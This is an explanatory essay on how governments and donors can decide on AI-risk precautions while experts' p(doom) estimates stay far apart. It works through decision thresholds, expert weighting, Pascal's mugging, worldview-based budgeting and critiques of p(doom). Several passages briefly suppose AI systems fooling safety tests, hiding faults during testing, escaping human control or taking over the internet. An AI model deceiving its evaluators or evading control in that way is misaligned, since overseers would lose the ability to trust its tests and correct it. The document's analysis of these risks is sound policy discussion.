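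The benchmark forecast in the joint statement is also close to coming true. It included ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. Both sides had allowed for this, so it doesn't favour either.

Evidence on self-improvement would be more useful. The *AI 2027* authors estimated that progress was running at 65% of the pace they had predicted, but a participant in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts points out that this figure mainly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centres. By the authors' own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of what they had predicted by then. Anthropic has since reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August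 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The figure somewhat supports *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still expect the slower parts of research to hold back the rest.

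## Making decisions while experts remain far apart

Most of the questions that could show which camp is right stay open until 2030 or later, but governments, companies and donors have to act before then. Many of their decisions don't depend on whose estimate of the risk is correct, and a short calculation can help identify the ones that do.

### When the disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs c and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L. If the loss would otherwise happen with probability p, the precaution prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. That is more than it costs if

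p > c / (rL)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. A precaution that costs 1 unit and cuts the risk of losing 1,000 units by a tenth has a threshold of 1%.

The midpoint between the two camps' estimates of 0.12% and 20% is 1.7% or about 10%, depending on the scale. Both figures are above 1%, so a reader who accepts either should take this precaution. If the threshold were 5%, only a reader who accepts the 10% figure should take it. The table applies the same test to four invented precautions against a loss of 1,000 units.

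| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Estimates above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI accidents | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.12%, 1.7%, 10%, 20% |
| Independent testing | 1 | 10% | 1% | 1.7%, 10%, 20% |
| Slower development | 20 | 40% | 5% | 10%, 20% |
| A long halt | 120 | 80% | 15% | 20% |

These thresholds compare each precaution with doing nothing. A halt costs 100 units more than slower development and removes only another 40% of the risk, so the threshold for going from slower development to a halt is 25%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should therefore not conclude that a halt is best.

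The p in the formula is the risk without the precaution, which may differ from the p(doom) that people publish. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, illustrates this with an asteroid. If we were sure to divert any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but canceling the diversion for that reason would be a mistake. The commenter doubts that anyone can define a risk "without precautions" for AI, since companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

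The other quantities are uncertain too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a government deciding whether to sign a treaty to halt the most advanced AI. Wrongly refusing could lead to human extinction, while if the government signed when it shouldn't have, the country would lose economic, scientific and medical benefits and could fall behind countries that stayed out or cheated. If the halt in the table removed only 20% of the risk because rivals carried on, its threshold would rise from 15% to 60%. Two ministers who both put the risk at 20% could therefore disagree about the treaty because only one of them trusts other governments.

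Working out the threshold first can save effort, because a more precise estimate is useless if every plausible estimate leads to the same decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes this approach. It examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster economic growth, and does not predict the risk itself.

Cheap measures can be worth their cost even at low estimates of the risk. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That reduction is a tenth of a percentage point, which is 1% of the risk for someone who puts it at 10% but more than four fifths of it for someone who puts it at 0.12%. If mathematicians could instead remove only 1% of the risk, the person at 0.12% should still expect them to save nearly 100,000 lives, enough to justify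 paying quite a few mathematicians.

### Sceptics who reject even 1%

In the adversarial collaboration organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12%, so most of them thought 1% was too high. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who spent almost 20 years in investment banking and private equity, goes further. In his debate with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", even though he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year. He argues that competition between many AI systems, in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, will stop any one system from taking control of the future.

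This zero depends partly on his definition of doom. He also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded in favour of silicon, which many people would call doom. Unlike an estimate of 0.12%, zero can't be raised by any evidence, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. If he allowed a 1% chance that his market argument fails, and a 5% risk of catastrophe in that case, his estimate would be 0.05%. On most policies this would lead to the same decisions as zero, but he could raise it in response to bad news.

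Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also object to the 1% estimate. They accept that a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, possibly including a stop to AI development, so they want to know what supports the number. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall much more on some people than others, as with restrictions on AI models that companies release for anyone to download and modify.

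It is reasonable to demand firmer grounds for a halt than for a reporting rule. But people who would die in an AI catastrophe haven't agreed to the risk, and they could reasonably reject a company's belief that it is negligible. Who has to prove their case depends on whether building advanced AI is more like publishing a book, which anyone may do unless the state has a reason to intervene, or running a nuclear plant, whose operator has to show that it is safe. AI experts have no special authority on which comparison is right.

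### Why one alarmed expert can dominate

Suppose a reader gives each expert i a weight wᵢ, the probability that this expert's view is the right one to follow. If that expert puts the risk at pᵢ, the precaution prevents an expected loss of

rL × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

The sum in brackets is a weighted arithmetic mean. With weights of this kind, expected-value reasoning requires the arithmetic mean because the expected loss is proportional to the risk. Other pooling rules may suit other purposes.

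A single high estimate can then decide whether a reader takes a precaution. Suppose a reader mostly believes the dismissive expert, whose estimate is 0.12%, and is considering a precaution with a threshold of 5%. If the other expert's estimate is 20%, the reader must give it a weight of about 25% to reach the threshold. If it is 99%, the figure Field cites for Roman Yampolskiy, a weight of only 5% is enough.

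The weight a reader gives an expert should be the probability that the expert's model of the danger is right, but people may give a well-known expert 5% out of politeness. The weights also have to add up to 100%, so a reader who gives 5% to each of twenty alarmed writers has nothing left for anyone else.

### Very large losses and Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you with something astronomically valuable. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying. But however small a chance you give the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

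Critics think some arguments about AI work in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, preventing it is always everybody's top priority. A very large L makes the threshold in the formula tiny. Suppose the threshold for independent testing is 1% when L counts only the eight billion people alive today. If L also counts a million times as many future people, the threshold falls to one in a hundred million. The lowest estimate in the adversarial collaboration, one in a million, is a hundred times higher than that, so the experts' disagreement about p would no longer matter.

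The objection has little force against someone who puts the risk at 10%, or even 1%. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that are much less likely than 1% a year. The objection applies to people who admit that the risk is minute and still want it to override everything else. They also have to consider that a halt might slightly raise the risk, for example by giving less careful developers the lead. A huge L magnifies that possibility as much as the benefit.

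One way to avoid the mugging is to ignore probabilities below some floor, such as one in a million. But the result depends on how finely people divide the threat. A thousand separate dangers of one in two million each fall below the floor, though together they amount to 0.05%. Another way is to limit L, by counting only people now alive or by letting each additional life add less value than the one before. This keeps ordinary estimates relevant, but it requires a moral judgement that many alarmed experts reject. A decision-maker can also limit how much of the budget is allocated according to any one view, however high the stakes would be if that view were right.

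### Letting each worldview recommend a policy

Richard Ngo developed this last idea in 2022. He proposed that people who can't merge several worldviews into one should work out recommendations under each worldview, then combine those recommendations instead of the probabilities.

He worried that combining probabilities too early loses the connections between them. Suppose an alarmed expert thinks advanced AI systems will usually fool safety tests, while a dismissive expert thinks the tests work well but have little harm to prevent.

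| | Risk | Share of it that tests remove | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed expert | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Dismissive expert | 0.12% | 50% | 0.06% |
| Reader who averages the first two columns | 10.06% | 25.5% | 2.6% |

With 1,000 units at stake, the alarmed expert thinks the tests are worth 2 units and the dismissive expert thinks they are worth 0.6. Both would refuse to give up 5 units for them. A reader who averaged the two experts' answers to each question would value the tests at about 26 units and would give up the 5.

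Averaging only the last column would fix the problem in this example. Ngo thinks this fix often fails because worldviews may have different values and no common unit for comparing them. A worldview vulnerable to Pascal's mugging could also produce expected values so large that they would determine every decision.

In his alternative, people first judge how useful each worldview's advice is likely to be, based on its record. Each worldview's supporters then identify the decisions they care about most. Finally, people combine the advice, giving a worldview more weight if its advice is likely to be useful and on the decisions its supporters care about most. This could work like a parliament in which each worldview's supporters get votes in proportion to its weight. They could save votes for important issues, and a policy's chance of being adopted would be proportional to the votes cast for it.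 A simpler version gives each worldview's supporters a share of the budget. The alarmed could spend theirs on methods for controlling AI, and the dismissive could spend theirs on protecting power grids from hackers.

Dividing money among causes often sacrifices less good than it seems to. Open Philanthropy, which uses a similar approach, once estimated that in some causes, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. If that holds for all ten of a foundation's causes, and one is five times as good as each of the others, spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving everything to the best cause achieves about 10. If the best cause were a thousand times as good, giving it everything would achieve about 2,000 units, compared with 1,009 from spreading the money. Someone who gives $100 doesn't have this reason to spread it, because so small a donation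 won't exhaust the opportunities in any cause.

Ngo sees another advantage in how his approach treats overconfidence. An expert who says 95% when 50% would be reasonable may still rank research projects in the same order, so the error harms their advice less than their forecast. Accurate forecasters can also give poor advice, because someone who rejects every extreme claim will nearly always be right but may miss the one opportunity or danger that matters more than all the rest.

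Ngo admits that it is hard to combine policies when there are only two options, and that we have less evidence about how good people's advice is than about how good their predictions are. The first problem is serious for AI. A halt that covers half the leading companies may satisfy neither camp. In Ngo's parliament, a worldview that favored a halt and held 30% of the votes on it would have a 30% chance of getting one, but a government would probably be unwilling to announce that it had decided the matter by lottery.

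John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, called the policy approach "totally the wrong direction" because it treats each worldview as a black box. In his experience, worldviews consist of a few claims about how the world works and support no strong predictions about most other things, so they rarely conflict. When they do, he thinks people should find out why each claim usually holds and which one fails in the new case. In the example about testing, the dismissive expert may rely on engineers' long record of finding faults by testing. A reader could ask whether that record includes any product that hid its faults during tests.

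Ngo replied that he was describing cases in which people have almost no ability to resolve such conflicts, and Wentworth said they might mostly agree. Wentworth's advice seems the better place to start, because a reader who learns why two experts disagree can apply it to later decisions. But the participants in the adversarial collaboration spent eight weeks examining each other's worldviews and remained far apart. Someone who has to allocate a budget this year would do better to divide the money than to act as if the disagreement were settled.

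### Ranges in place of single numbers

A decision-maker can also keep the whole range of estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes human control, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers a diagram of the full distribution, which shows that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

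When people have to make a decision once and can't postpone it, the only part of the risk distribution they need is its mean. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%. The risk is probably low, but the mean is 8.6%, which is above the 5% threshold that justifies slower development.

The distribution becomes useful when people can learn more before they act. In this example, slowing down immediately has an expected net benefit of 14.4 units. If research could first reveal the true risk, development would slow only in the dangerous case, and the expected net benefit would rise to 24 units. The research is therefore worth up to 9.6 units if waiting for it doesn't add to the danger, a value that can't be calculated from the 8.6% alone.

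Some decision-makers won't assign probabilities to the different estimates and use only their range. This works well if the threshold lies outside the range. For a range of 0.12% to 20%, they should accept a precaution with a threshold of 0.1% and reject one with a threshold of 30%. When the threshold lies inside the range, they need a further rule, such as choosing the option whose worst mistake would lose the least. Slowing down would waste about 19.5 units if the risk is 0.12%, while failing to slow down would forgo a net benefit of 60 units if it is 20%, so the rule favours slowing down. But if the highest estimate on the panel were 3%, slowing down would lose more than it gained at every estimate, and the rule would reject it. A rule that depends only on the ends of the range gives the most extreme experts, and whoever invited them, even more influence than the arithmetic mean does.

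### Measures that both camps can accept

Experts disagree less about moderate harm than about the worst cases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", while the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. If moderate harms are enough to justify a measure, decision-makers can adopt it without resolving that disagreement.

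Preparing for pandemics is a good example, because many alarmed experts fear that AI could help someone design a virus. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (October 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that society spends far too little on preventing such disasters. According to a 2019 report they cite, a pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy, while adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. At $2 per person, the whole world would spend about $16 billion a year to prepare for a loss of more than $4 trillion. If preparation halved that loss, it would be worth the cost as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.7% a year, even without counting lives saved or any added risk from AI. A chance of that size is plausible, since the 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions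 of people little more than a century ago.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for cybersecurity. The insurance market Lloyd's doesn't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet, the two sceptics called the wording somewhat hyperbolic but said the possibility deserved study.

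Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI but have spent years criticising environmental predictions of disaster. They discuss a RAND Corporation study which concluded that a nuclear war started with AI's help could not cause extinction, because there are too few working warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, so the writers think extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety. The formula supports them, since a disaster a hundredth as bad as extinction but a hundred times as likely justifies the same spending. They also say the necessary measures are less sweeping than either those who predict catastrophe or their critics suggest.

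Divided experts can also support measures that would reduce their uncertainty. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that such experts can agree on better ways of measuring AI and on procedures for settling open questions. In their joint statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* authors and Narayanan and Kapoor also endorsed independent audits. Governments could go further and decide now what they will do if an auditor finds a specified danger. An alarmed expert should expect to need such a rule, and a dismissive expert who thinks the finding very unlikely should expect the rule to impose almost no burden.

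The camps disagree about whether such measures are enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. AI Futures Project replies that nobody can separate the "speculative" risks from the rest and give them a lower priority. If the true risk is 20% and resilience removes a tenth of it, 18% remains. The measures that both camps accept are worth taking early, but agreeing on them does not settle whether to slow or halt AI development.

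### The case against using p(doom) in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should leave p(doom) out of that argument. They first published their essay in July 2024 and reissued it in October 2026, when they said the estimates had become no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies and private individuals using forecasts, so their argument doesn't apply to a reader choosing a career or a charity. They argue that governments have to justify costly policies to the public, and they examine the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

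A forecaster could deduce a probability from a reliable model. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, which leaves only the jewel's location uncertain. Scientists can similarly estimate how often large asteroids should hit by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much shakier, and the result doesn't show whether people would stay in control.

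A forecaster could instead work by induction from similar events, as car insurers do with past accidents. The forecaster must choose a reference class, the set of events that count as similar. Insurers' estimates might vary by about 20% depending on that choice. For AI, people have compared human extinction with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't use any of these to learn how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration started from different comparisons, which supports this objection.

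That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart of the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and mostly found speculation that anyone might offer.

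They also argue that a track record can't show who overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never goes below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing that the first is better would take around a trillion forecasts with the Brier score and around a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common measure. These numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, something like a thousand would be enough with the logarithmic score. But no one has a thousand settled questions about AI catastrophes, so the objection still holds in practice.

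People also interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into exact numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

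The usual reply is that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. If it rejects a precaution that would be worth taking at a risk of 1% or more, it acts as though the risk were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves. They say restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they want policies that would help even if that risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, who studies AI risk, replied in a comment on their essay that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also help if the risk is high.

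Englander is right that uncertainty doesn't favour leaving AI unrestricted. But decision-makers don't always believe the probability that their decision implies. A jury may think a defendant is probably guilty and still acquit him because the evidence is too weak to justify imprisoning him. Similarly, a government could put the risk at 3% and still reject a precaution with a threshold of 1%, because it thinks the state needs stronger evidence before it restricts what people may do. It would then owe the public an explanation of how strong the evidence has to be, and why they should bear a 3% risk until someone finds that evidence.
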